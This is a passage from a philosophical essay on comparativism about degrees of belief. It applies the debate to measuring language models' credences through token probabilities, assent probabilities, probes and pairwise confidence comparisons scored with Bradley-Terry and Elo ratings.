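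Elliott (2020), in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, rejects this version of the objection even though he is a critic of comparativism. One rod is five times as long as another if it is as long as five separate copies of the other laid end to end. This explanation of "five times as long" uses no numerical scale. Stefánsson and other comparativists explain ratios of confidence in the same way, but they join incompatible propositions with "or" instead of laying rods end to end. "Two or more" amounts to "two, or three, or four, or five, or six", and Sally is as confident in each of these five outcomes as she is in a one. This is what it means for her to be five times as confident in "two or more" as in a one. The squared scale represents the same fact as a ratio of 25 to 1.

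The answer works only if there are enough copies. Copies of a rod are plentiful, but a confidence ordering may have few ties or none. Stefánsson therefore assumes that a person can divide the possibilities into pieces she is equally confident in, so that every proposition she ranks above a contradiction ties with some collection of those pieces. The game-show contestant's ordering of her three doors contained no such pieces, so several probability functions fitted it.

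Someone whose ordering includes coin tosses can often use them to define how much more confident she is in one thing than in another. But Elliott imagines Sally, who is almost omniscient. She has narrowed the possibilities to two worlds, and she is much more confident in one than in the other. Coin tosses can't help her, because each world already settles how every toss lands, so they give her no equally likely copies of the less likely world to add up. Yet knowing nearly everything surely hasn't made her unable to believe one thing *much* more than another.

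A comparativist could reply that "much more" has no meaning in such a bare case and only seems to, just as it can seem meaningful to say that 30°C is twice as hot as 15°C. This is a fair reply to an intuition about an outlandish example, but it is harder to defend if the supposed difference shows up in how people act.

### The same ordering with different strengths

Suppose three horses, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are in a race that one of them must win. Sally's credences on Monday and Tuesday are:

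| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In this example, which adapts one of Elliott's cases, she orders all eight propositions about the winner the same way on both days. She is as confident in Cedar as in "Ash or Birch", and more confident in Birch than in Ash. A bet that loses her £20 if Ash wins, gains her £10 if Birch wins and pays nothing if Cedar wins has an expected value of +£2 on Monday and −£1 on Tuesday, so she should accept it on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. The natural explanation of her change of mind is that she was more than twice as confident in Birch as in Ash on Monday, but not on Tuesday. A strict comparativist can't give that explanation, because none of her comparisons has changed.

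But an ordinary person also compares a horse's chance of winning with the chances of many other events. If Sally has opinions about lotteries, her credence that Ash will win should move past her credence that certain lottery tickets will win between Monday and Tuesday, which would change her ordering. The example therefore counts against deriving credences from a small ordering, but it is weaker against a comparativist who considers everything a person could compare.

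Elliott has another case that richness doesn't help with. Sally's ordering is now so fine that exactly one probability function agrees with it. But she has read too much sceptical philosophy, and she thinks that one should never be fully certain of anything, even a truth of logic. If p is the matching probability function, her actual strengths of belief are

0.98 × p(X) + 0.01

for every proposition X. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", gets 0.99, and a contradiction gets 0.01. The formula leaves the ordering as it was.

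She prefers $90 in cash to a gamble that pays $100 if the tautology is true and costs her $1,000 if it isn't, because she values the gamble at 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $89. She also prefers a gamble that pays $100 if the tautology is true and $100,000 if it isn't to $1,000 in cash, because she values that gamble at $1,099. If her credences were p, both choices would be absurd. Elliott argues that it is better to describe her as acting sensibly on an odd opinion than as acting absurdly on impeccable ones.

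In reply to a related objection, James Joyce has warned against changing the scale of belief without also changing the rule for choice. Zynda's example shows why, since putting 7.3 into the old rule gives nonsensical predictions. Elliott agrees with the warning but doesn't think it applies to Sally. Her 0.99 is a relabelled 1 only if a person believes completely whatever she believes most. The comparativist can hold this, but it is a claim about the mind and needs an argument.

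Ties don't settle the matter either. Suppose Sally is equally confident in three incompatible propositions, one of which must be true. On the comparativist's account of ratios, she is half as confident in any one of them as in "one of the other two", with values of 1/3 and 2/3. But some theories of choice allow strengths of belief that don't add up like probabilities. On such a theory, her bets could fit values of 1/4 and 3/4, which would make her only a third as confident, even though the ordering is the same.

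A person's credences could depend on more than her comparisons. They could also depend on which claims she judges to be evidence for others, which claims she judges to be independent, her preferences, or her history of evidence. Any of these additions could distinguish people whose orderings are the same. Elliott grants this but points out that it leaves "much more confident" unexplained. If Sally and her friend Bob differ in which claims they regard as evidence for which, someone still has to explain what about that difference makes her *much* more confident than he is. Elliott considers the version that adds preferences the most plausible, and it fits naturally with his own preferred way of getting numbers from choices.

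### Comparing one person with another

The question of whether the top of an ordering always means certainty comes up again when we compare people. We readily say that Ann is more confident of rain than Bill is. But on the comparativist view, each person's confidence consists in their own ordering, and neither ordering compares Ann's confidence with Bill's.

Stefánsson's solution assumes that any two rational people have equally strong beliefs in whatever they fully believe, such as a tautology, and in whatever they believe least. This gives their orderings a common top and bottom. If each ordering is also rich enough to determine distances between propositions, one can compare how far rain lies below the top for Ann and for Bill. If it lies 0.2 below for Ann and 0.4 below for Bill, Ann is more confident that it will rain. This result doesn't depend on which scale one uses, as long as it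 is the same for both people.

Elliott replies with a parody. In a finite universe made of atoms, we can rank every object by mass and then by volume. The whole universe comes top of both rankings and the empty object comes bottom. If we assume that the universe has as much mass as it has volume, and that the same goes for the empty object, we can work out whether a stone has more mass than a cloud has volume. Nobody would take this to show that mass and volume are comparable. The result depends entirely on the assumption that the two scales have equal ends, as it does in the case of Ann and Bill.

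An obvious reply is that confidence is the same kind of thing in Ann and Bill, while mass and volume are different kinds of thing. The top of the ordering seems to play the same role in both people. When rain is at the top for either of them, that person treats a gamble that pays out if it rains as though the payout were certain. Elliott accepts that this would justify the assumption, but then the same reasoning applies to every lower level of confidence. Anyone whose confidence is halfway between the bottom and the top values the gamble halfway between its worse and better outcomes. We could therefore define 50% confidence by its effect on the value of gambles, as Ramsey did, without using the ordering.

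Elliott also considers when people can meaningfully compare quantities. Sometimes they are comparing the same quantity, perhaps measured in both kilograms and pounds. Height and width are comparable because both are distances in space. Pure ratios are also comparable, because their units cancel. For example, a refractive index is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in some material, and it can sensibly be called greater than another pure ratio. Elliott argues that credence is a pure ratio too. On Ramsey's method it is one difference in utility divided by another, which would explain why we express it in percentages and have no unit for it. If so, Ann's and Bill's credences are comparable even if their utilities are not.

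The comparativist can try to make credence a pure ratio too, by defining it as a proposition's distance from the bottom of the ordering divided by the distance from bottom to top. Elliott objects that this ratio is a new quantity and isn't confidence, and that the same move would make "mass" comparable with "volume". But we can sensibly compare such shares, since a star may well contain a larger share of the universe's mass than of its volume. A comparativist could accept the parallel and say that when we compare Ann's confidence with Bill's, we are only ever comparing shares. To refute her, Elliott needs a case in which two people occupy the same place in the same ordering but plainly differ in confidence. His best candidate is the sceptical Sally, and one's view of this part of the dispute will largely depend on how convincing one finds her case.

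### People who break the axioms

Comparativists explain "twice as confident" by treating "or" as addition. This works if a person's ordering can be represented by a probability function, but ordinary people's orderings often can't be. In a well-known experiment, many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Every bank teller either is or isn't active in the movement, so any additive function that fitted this judgment would have to give "Linda is a bank teller who is not active in the feminist movement" a negative value.

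People who commit the conjunction fallacy still seem to have strengths of belief. Elliott observes that one person might be slightly more confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, while another is much more confident, and that they would bet differently. But if credences exist only where the axioms hold, neither person has credences.

One reply is that comparativism is a theory of ideally rational people, to be extended later. Elliott finds this unsatisfactory because "twice as confident" should mean the same thing whoever it describes. Another reply is to assign people whose confidence orderings violate the axioms the numbers from the nearest ordering that satisfies them. These numbers may be the wrong ones, since the nearest coherent ordering may predict different bets from the ones those people would make.

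A bolder move is to count impossible worlds as possibilities, such as worlds where Linda is a feminist bank teller and not a bank teller. With enough of these worlds, a probability function can fit even these judgments. But most sets of worlds then don't correspond to anything that anyone could believe, and joining propositions with "or" no longer works as the comparativist's account of ratios requires.

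In *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, Elliott (2020) tried a more promising approach for comparativists, asking how far they can weaken the axioms and still explain ratios. He started from Ramsey's remark that to believe something to degree 2/3 is to be as confident in it as in "P or Q", when one thinks P, Q and R equally likely and knows that exactly one of them is true.

Suppose Sally is certain that tomorrow will bring exactly one of sun, rain and snow. She is as confident of sun as of "rain or snow", and she is equally confident of rain and snow. Certainty gets the value 1. Sun and "rain or snow" split it equally, so each gets 1/2. Rain and snow split the 1/2 between them, so each gets 1/4. In general, if a person divides a proposition into m parts, is equally confident in each, and has no confidence that any two are true together, then any n of the parts joined by "or" get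 n/m of the proposition's value.

Two conditions replace the usual axioms. R-Scalability requires that every proposition get a value through some series of such steps, starting from the propositions at the top and bottom of the ordering. R-Coherence requires that the values respect the ordering, so that P ≽ Q exactly when P's value is at least as high as Q's. R-Coherence also guarantees that no proposition gets two values by different routes. Elliott proved that if both conditions hold, exactly one function assigns these values, and it agrees with the ordering. When the ordering also satisfies the usual axioms, this function is the familiar probability function.

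Even a very confused ordering can satisfy both conditions. Elliott constructs one over sixteen propositions that ranks a tautology level with a contradiction, at 1/2 each, and ranks four other propositions above them. It violates de Finetti's nontriviality and nonnegativity, as well as Scott's axiom. If some propositions can't get a value, one can drop R-Scalability and use a set of functions, but these may fail to capture some of the ratios.

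The comparativist can't weaken the requirements beyond R-Coherence. Elliott showed that if an ordering violates it, no function can both agree with the ordering and respect the comparativist's account of ratios, provided that the lowest-ranked propositions get zero and the ordering doesn't rank all propositions equally. An accounting error is enough to violate R-Coherence. Suppose Sally is equally confident in 201 propositions, divided into a group of 100 and a group of 101, and no two propositions in the same group can both be true. She should be more confident that the larger group contains a truth than that the smaller one does, but she mistakenly ranks both claims equal to the same proposition R. Each member of the smaller group must then have 1/100 of R's value, and each member of the larger group 1/101. Since she is equally confident in all of them, their values must also be equal,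 which is impossible unless R's value is zero.

Under natural assumptions, the Linda judgments also violate R-Coherence. Ramseyan comparativism therefore covers some incoherent people, but not those who commit the well-documented conjunction fallacy. Elliott leaves open the empirical question of how many people satisfy his conditions.

### Sets of functions and an alternative

Many of the problems so far come from asking for a single number. A comparativist might try to avoid them by representing a person with a set of probability functions and treating as real only the comparisons on which all the functions agree. She would still have to say how the set determines the comparisons. Elliott illustrates the difficulty with a magician's coin that may be biased to any degree in either direction. Let each function in Sally's set correspond to one possible bias b, from 0 to 1. The probability of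 heads on the next toss is b, and the probability of heads on both of the next two tosses is b². Heads on the next toss is therefore more probable than heads on both, except when b is 0 or 1, when the two are equally probable.

Is she more confident in one head than in two? Elliott finds three answers in the literature:

- On the usual reading, yes, because every function makes one head at least as probable and some make it more probable.
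- Eva (2019) requires all the functions to make it strictly more probable, or all to make the two equal. Since neither is the case, the propositions are incomparable for her.
- On a reading based on Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, she is at least as confident in one head as in two, but neither more confident nor equally confident.

The same set of functions therefore represents three different states of mind, depending on the convention.

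A rival to the comparativist reading treats each probability function as one way of making vague beliefs precise. This is plausible if all the functions assign a proposition a probability between 0.339 and 0.341, since people with credences in that range would act in much the same way. But for the magician's coin, the probabilities assigned to heads range from 0 to 1. Sally does not behave even roughly like someone certain of heads or someone certain of tails, so it is hard to see how both could be precise versions of her state.

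Elliott's main objection to the comparativist reading is that the same confidence ordering can call for different choices. Suppose Sally is more confident in p than in its negation, has the usual attitudes to tautologies and contradictions, and her ordering contains nothing else. Any set of probability functions that all put p above 1/2 and below 1 gives this ordering. Now let her choose between $1 if p is true and $2 if p is false. The first option is better when the probability of p exceeds 2/3. If all her functions put p above 2/3, she should take the first option, and if all put it below, she should take the second. If some put it above and some below, the answer depends on the decision theory. Every well-known theory of choice for sets of functions gives different advice in at least some of these cases, although the ordering is the same.

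This may seem to beg the question, because theories of choice idealise in many ways and a comparativist could regard information beyond the ordering as one more idealisation. Elliott answers that the other idealisations make sense for *some* possible agent. An agent could foresee every possible outcome, for example, even though people don't. If strict comparativism is true, differences beyond the ordering make no sense for any agent. He argues that decision theory and the theory of evidence both rely on such differences, that attempts to rebuild them from comparisons alone have made limited progress, and that it is reasonable to take successful theories at face value until someone does better. He doesn't claim that this refutes strict comparativism.

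His own alternative is functional. A set of probability functions represents whatever state best plays the role that our best theories of belief and choice give to that set, provided some state plays it well enough. If two sets lead to different choices or different reactions to evidence, they represent different states, even if nobody can express the difference as a comparison of confidence. He treats the whole system of beliefs as basic, since a list of credences can leave things out. In the magician's case, Sally's credences in one head and in two heads both range from 0 to 1, but she doesn't have the same attitude to both.

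The functional view is compatible with comparativism, because the best theories might turn out to require only orderings. The best current theories require more, so I think the argument favors numerical degrees of belief for now. A strict comparativist must either revise much of decision theory or accept that some apparent differences in belief are not real.

### What "confident" means

Philosophers in this debate assume that "more confident" expresses the relation that interests them. Goodman's claim that everyday degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities calls that assumption into question.

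Everyday usage gives the claim some support. Someone who has just tossed a fair coin, and not yet looked, could naturally say she is "not at all confident" that it landed heads, and say the same about tails. Yet she knows the chances, and her subjective probability for each is presumably 1/2. In this use, being confident seems to require being closer to sure, so a person can have no confidence in an outcome even when her probability for it is well above zero.

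Such answers would break the axioms if we took them as comparisons of credence. Suppose she says she is no more confident in heads than in a contradiction, and no more confident in tails. By quasi-additivity, adding tails to both sides of the first comparison makes "heads or tails" no more likely than tails, and so no more likely than a contradiction. Yet she is certain that the coin landed heads or tails. Her probabilities are coherent, and the problem comes entirely from the word "confident".

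The same could happen with any prompt that asks a language model which of two claims it is "more confident" in. An odd pattern in its answers could reflect how the phrase is used in English rather than incoherence in the model's credences, if it has any.

Asking which claim is "more probable" is ambiguous because, as Konek points out, people use "probability" for physical chances and for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, as well as for a person's own degrees of belief. The answer may therefore be about a coin or a body of evidence rather than about the respondent's degrees of belief. Asking for a preference between bets avoids both words, but the answer may then depend on attitudes to risk and unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's urn example. If the same ordering appears under all three wordings, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them.

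## Why might token probabilities fail to reveal a model's credences?

A language model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". These answers express the same proposition, but they are different strings, and the model gives each its own probability. Any probability the model gives to "It's" or "The" as the first word leaves less for "Canberra". So if the one-word answer has a probability of only 0.5, the model may be unsure of the capital, or it may just tend to reply in full sentences. Credences attach to propositions, so they can't simply be read off the probabilities of strings.

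The obvious fix is to sort the possible answers by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group, but Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that some answers are hard to sort. If a model predicts that a coin will land "probably heads", it is unclear how much of that answer's probability should count towards heads.

They also raise an objection that would remain even if the sorting were perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has to guess the next toss does best by always guessing heads, which is right 60% of the time. If it guessed heads 60% of the time and tails otherwise, it would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A perfect guesser that knew the odds would therefore give "heads" a probability of 1, although its credence in heads should be 0.6. For a model that merely continues text, the target is instead how often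 people write that a coin landed heads, and what people write about is not a fair sample of what happens. For instance, language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that, in scenarios governed by chance, two models always gave answers that the scenario allowed, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the theoretical ones.

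### From "yes" to a credence

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from strings to propositions. For any proposition p, one asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and looks at how likely it is to agree. The assent probability, as(p), is the total probability of all the replies that express agreement, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more":

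as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), summing over all assenting replies s

The dissent probability, ds(p), is the same sum for replies that express disagreement. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The division is there because some of the probability goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree. Suppose p is the proposition that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and the model's replies have these probabilities:

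| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other ways of agreeing | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.14 |
| Other ways of disagreeing | 0.01 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Declining to answer | 0.08 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.05 |

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider and reject three such "bridge principles". The simplest equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.55 here, but this leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". The second adds the other ways of agreeing, which gives 0.60, but this is still too low because models assign some probability to irrelevant words like "triangle". The third divides the probability of agreeing by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing, which gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. This is essentially the formula that Hofweber and colleagues defend. They also allow a shortcut that counts only "Yes"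 and "No", which gives 0.55/0.69, also about 0.80.

Keeling and Street object that the last principle leaves out "probably". Leaving out "triangle" makes sense because it expresses no attitude to the Danube, but "probably" does express one. Including it is difficult because there is no obvious way to combine the probability of the reply, 0.12, with the confidence that the reply expresses.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out such hedges so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credences, a question that makes little sense if the hedges help to determine the credences. But this can give odd results. If a model gives "Probably not" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.04, their method assigns it a credence of 0.6, even though it would answer "Probably not" nine times out of ten.

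Token probabilities can also depend on how the question is worded. According to Keeling and Street, models can give different probabilities when asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Hofweber and colleagues fix the opening words, but someone still has to choose a sentence to express p. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a good measure of belief should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" as for "the dog is to the left of the cup".

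A model with a general tendency to say yes could get a credence of 0.6 in both p and its negation. Hofweber and colleagues accept this consequence and treat it as a failure of rationality in the model rather than a problem with their definition. That may be right for some models, but the formula can't distinguish a model with incoherent credences from one that has coherent credences but gives answers skewed toward yes.

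Training that makes it more plausible that a model has beliefs may also make its probability of saying "yes" a worse guide to how strong those beliefs are. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs, because its internal states succeed or fail by how well they predict text, not by whether they are true. Further training that rewards truthful answers could turn those states into beliefs. But Wagner and Abend note that a model maximises its reward by putting all its probability on the best answer, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original probabilities.

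### Keeling and Street's three claims

Failed bridge principles are only part of Keeling and Street's argument. Their semantic claim is that scientists who describe a model as 75% confident generally mean it literally. The phrase can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because scientists ascribe confidence about all sorts of subjects, not only about which word comes next. Nor does it seem to refer merely to useful numbers that one can extract from a model. Many of these scientists want models to be honest about their own internal states, and they recognise that a model could give well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person. (Numbers are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims that get 80% are true.)

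Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credence" to mean a real mental state that helps explain behaviour, and they allow that a computer could have one if it had states that played the right role. Some evidence comes from probes, which are small separate programs that researchers train to read a model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true, so the model's internal states carry some information about truth. But this doesn't show that the states are beliefs, let alone beliefs that come in degrees. A probe could predict equally well by detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

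Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not detect them. When a model states a confidence of 75%, the program has drawn that answer at random from several it could have given. Asking many times reveals the spread of answers, but the spread depends on the user's settings. One of these is the temperature T, which changes the softmax function to

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

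A low sampling temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Users can also restrict sampling to the few most likely tokens, which makes almost any model look consistent. If a model has credences, changing the temperature should not change them.

Keeling and Street think one can avoid these distortions by using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the whole vocabulary. But they think we still lack an explanation of why credences would show up in the distribution of answers at all. This is a more serious worry than randomness, because people's numbers also vary slightly from day to day, and we don't conclude that their answers carry no information about their confidence.

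### Later replies

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the difficulty with output probabilities an "intractable" bridging problem. They also describe Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's more confident view that we can ascribe beliefs to models without studying their internal mechanisms. Cappelen and Dever argue that we reliably recognise when someone answers a question in everyday life, and that models answer questions too. Since answering makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, they conclude that we are justified in ascribing those to models as well. If this argument works, it strengthens the case that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show how strong any given belief is.

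In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues partly address the mismatch between strings and propositions. Using a measure based on sampling answers to open-ended questions, they found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are "remarkably well-calibrated" about the meaning of their answers and not just about the next token. So the probabilities of strings can carry good information about the claims that the strings express. But calibration isn't enough to make a number a credence, because a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitation. Hofweber and colleagues also think that base models in particular generally have no beliefs.

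Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state probabilities outright. This handles the coin example, since a model can answer "60% heads" without saying "heads" 60% of the time. But they want good estimates of what will happen. A model could provide those by repeating a reliable forecaster's numbers, so their proposal doesn't remove Keeling and Street's doubts about whether stated confidence reveals credence.

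Herrmann and Levinstein would rather look inside the model for a representation of truth that it uses to produce its answers. The probes they tested were not reliable enough to find one. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

### Do comparisons escape these doubts?

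A person's choice between dollar bets can reveal which of two claims they are more confident in. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this method doesn't work for a model, because it can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. We can still ask the model which claim it is more confident in, but its answer is just another string. Suppose claim A is that Canberra is the capital of Australia and claim B is that the Danube is longer than the Rhine. The model might give "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.2, with the rest going to replies such as "both equally". All the problems with "yes" and "no" answers could arise again, so a comparativist has to explain why "A rather than B" is better evidence of the model's confidence than a "yes" with a probability of 0.8.

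Even if token probabilities distort a model's credences, they can still show which of two claims the model is more confident in. Similarly, a bathroom scale that adds three kilos to everything still shows which of two suitcases is heavier. If training has made a model so cautious that credences of 0.9 and 0.8 come out as 0.75 and 0.65, their order is still right. The distortion doesn't have to be the same size for both claims, as long as a higher credence always produces a higher token probability.

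Temperature is a real example of a distortion that leaves the order alone. For two tokens A and B, the softmax formula gives

p_A / p_B = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

If "A" and "B" are the only possible tokens and "A" has a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1, its probability is about 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.67 at a temperature of 2. "A" remains more probable than "B" at every temperature, so although a single sampled answer could be "B", "A" will appear more often over enough samples.

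This argument supports relying on order more than on size, but it doesn't particularly favour pairwise questions as a way to obtain the order. One could also ask about each claim separately and keep only the order of the two assent probabilities. A general tendency to say yes would then raise both probabilities but might leave their order unchanged.

### When the distortion affects one side

To see when the argument fails, suppose that the scores behind the answers "A" and "B" differ as follows:

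z_A − z_B = k(c_A − c_B) + (b_A − b_B)

Here c_A and c_B are the model's credences in the two claims, k is a positive number, and b_A and b_B stand for everything else that pushes the model towards each answer. These biases cancel if they are equal, but otherwise they can reverse the answer. With k = 10, credences of 0.70 in A and 0.62 in B contribute 0.8 in favour of A. If B sounds more familiar and has an extra bias of 1, the model will favour B. If the credence in A were 0.95, the credences would contribute 3.3, and the model would still favour A despite the same bias. So comparisons are more trustworthy when the model's credences in the two claims are far apart.

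A model may, for example, be biased towards whichever claim comes first. A researcher can ask again with the claims in the opposite order and average the two differences in score. This cancels the advantage of coming first if it is the same both times.

The effect of familiarity is harder to remove, because it favours the same claim wherever that claim appears in the question. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models are generally biased towards "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. If that bias carries over when someone asks whether heads or tails is more likely, it will favour heads in either order, so reversing the options won't remove it. The bias towards green bananas could similarly affect a comparison between "bananas are usually green" and "bananas are usually yellow".

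Wording can also favour one claim over the other. Suppose a model can express support for claim A by replying either "A" or "Canberra", and it gives each of those replies a probability of 0.3 and "B" a probability of 0.4. Claim A then has the higher total, 0.6 to 0.4. At a temperature of 0.25, however, B has the higher total, about 0.61 to 0.39, because a low temperature favours the most likely single reply. Changing the temperature preserves the order of individual tokens, but it can change the order of groups of replies with the same meaning. Requiring a single-letter reply avoids this problem, but the wording of the claims themselves can still affect the probabilities, for example if one of them contains a "not".

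A model's answers could be consistent and still be biased by familiarity. If the bias for each claim is fixed, it combines with the model's credence to give a single score, and ranking claims by a single score never produces a loop. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly point out that a representation can pass tests of coherence without representing what the model believes, because many other properties are coherent, including what most Westerners believe.

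The cancelling argument also assumes that the model has credences, which the biases distort. As stated, it supports comparisons only as *evidence* of those credences, which is a weaker claim than comparativism. A comparativist can restate the argument without numbers by supposing that the model has an underlying confidence ordering and that its answers preserve it. But she would then have to explain in terms of comparisons why a bias can reverse a narrow gap in confidence but not a wide one.

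The argument also does not supply the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. It shows that some distortions would not matter if a model's confidence influenced its answers, but it gives no reason to think that confidence has this influence. Experiments that alter a model's internal states could provide evidence that it does. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for the internal states that represent a statement as true or false, changed them, and checked whether the model became worse at judging the statement. A similar experiment on pairwise judgments could alter only the representation of claim A and test whether the model switched its answer from A to B.

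## How are confidence comparisons drawn from a language model, and are they informative?

Language models tend to use only a few numbers when users ask them to score their own confidence. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 gave a score of 0.9 to half of its answers across 12 sets of questions. A score that half the answers share can't help a user decide which of them to check. Models may use so few numbers because they have seen few examples of finely graded confidence, since people write "I am 100% confident" far more readily than careful estimates. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore ask the model only which of two answers it is more confident in, and calculate scores from many such judgments.

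### From pairs of questions to scores

The model first answers every question in a set. A program then pairs each question with others at random, shows the model both questions and its own answers, and asks, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The model has to pick one, so it can't report a tie or say how much more confident it is. Fifteen pairings for each of 250 questions give 3,750 comparisons, which cover at most 12% of the 31,125 possible pairs. The program asks about each pair in only one order, but every question comes first about as often as it comes second, so a general bias towards the first question should add noise without favouring particular questions.

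The next step is to turn the list of wins and losses into one score per question. The simplest score is the share of comparisons that a question wins. This can mislead when the program has sampled only some of the pairs, because a question may win often just by facing weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each question i a positive strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

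A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), an earlier comparison of the two methods found almost no difference when every pair was available and a small advantage for Bradley-Terry when only some pairs were.

Suppose a model has answered questions about the capital of Australia, the length of the Danube and the date of a treaty. It is then asked three times, in different words, whether it is more confident about the capital or the Danube, and it picks the capital twice. It also picks the Danube over the treaty two times out of three. Strengths of 4 for the capital, 2 for the Danube and 1 for the treaty fit these results exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both 2/3. These strengths also imply that the model would pick the capital over the treaty 4/(4 +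 1) = 80% of the time, although it never compared that pair. Strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well, since only the ratios matter.

If a question wins all its comparisons, raising its score always makes the results more probable, so the score has no best value. Shrivastava and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty for extreme scores. The fitting also works when the model's judgments contain loops, so getting a score for every question doesn't show that the judgments were consistent.

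Elo rating, which comes from chess, reaches similar scores one comparison at a time. Every question starts with the same rating, such as 1,000. If r_i and r_j are the current ratings, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

After each comparison, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points, where P was its predicted chance of winning, and the loser loses the same number. Surprising results therefore change the ratings more. For example, a question rated 1,200 has a 76% chance of beating one rated 1,000. With K = 32, the value *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) uses, it gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't.

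The displayed Elo equation in Shrivastava and colleagues' paper reverses the two ratings, which would make the higher-rated question more likely to lose. Their step-by-step algorithm has them in the right order. The algorithm also uses one constant, 400 by default, for both the scale and K, which sets the size of each update. The first result between two equally rated questions therefore moves each rating by 200 points, instead of the 16 points it would move with K = 32. Large steps let ratings adapt quickly but make them noisy (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

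Elo and Bradley-Terry make the same assumption about how scores relate to results. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a Bradley-Terry strength, plus a constant, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 correspond to ratings spaced about 120 points apart. But Bradley-Terry fits all the comparisons at once, whereas Elo's result can depend on the order in which they arrive. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, an extension of Elo that represents each question's score as a bell curve, which generally narrows as results come in.

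Finally, they rescale the scores so that the lowest in the set is 0 and the highest is 1. This keeps the order but doesn't turn the scores into probabilities of being right. Even if a model answered every question correctly, the answer it was least confident in would still get a 0.

### What the comparisons predicted

The tests used five leading models of the time and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects including medicine, law, physics and common sense, with 250 questions from each set. The main measure, selective classification AUC, reflects how accurate a model is when it can withhold its least confident answers. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets three right. If it is least confident in the wrong answer, its accuracy on its top one, two, three and four answers is 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, which averages 94%. If it is most confident in the wrong answer, its accuracy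 is 0%, 50%, 67% and 75%, which averages 48%. Selective classification AUC is essentially this average over a whole dataset.

Shrivastava and colleagues compared their method with direct scoring, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1 in a single reply. They also tested self-consistency, which samples 15 answers and scores for each question and combines them. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, in per cent, using the best of the three ways of calculating scores for each model.

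| Model | Direct scoring | Self-consistency | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.4 |

Comparisons beat direct scoring for every model, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 405B. Both methods used the same answers, so the gains come from ordering them better. But direct scoring called the model only once per question and ordered tied answers at random. Some of the gain may therefore come from making many more judgments, which separate answers that a single coarse score leaves tied.

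Self-consistency is the fairer baseline because it used as many calls per question as comparisons did. Comparisons beat it by 4.9 points for Llama, 1.8 for GPT-4o and 1.0 or less for the other models, except Sonnet, where they did slightly worse. Even these figures may overstate the benefit of comparisons, because self-consistency can change the model's answer as well as its confidence score, and the measure depends on how many answers are correct as well as how well the scores order them.

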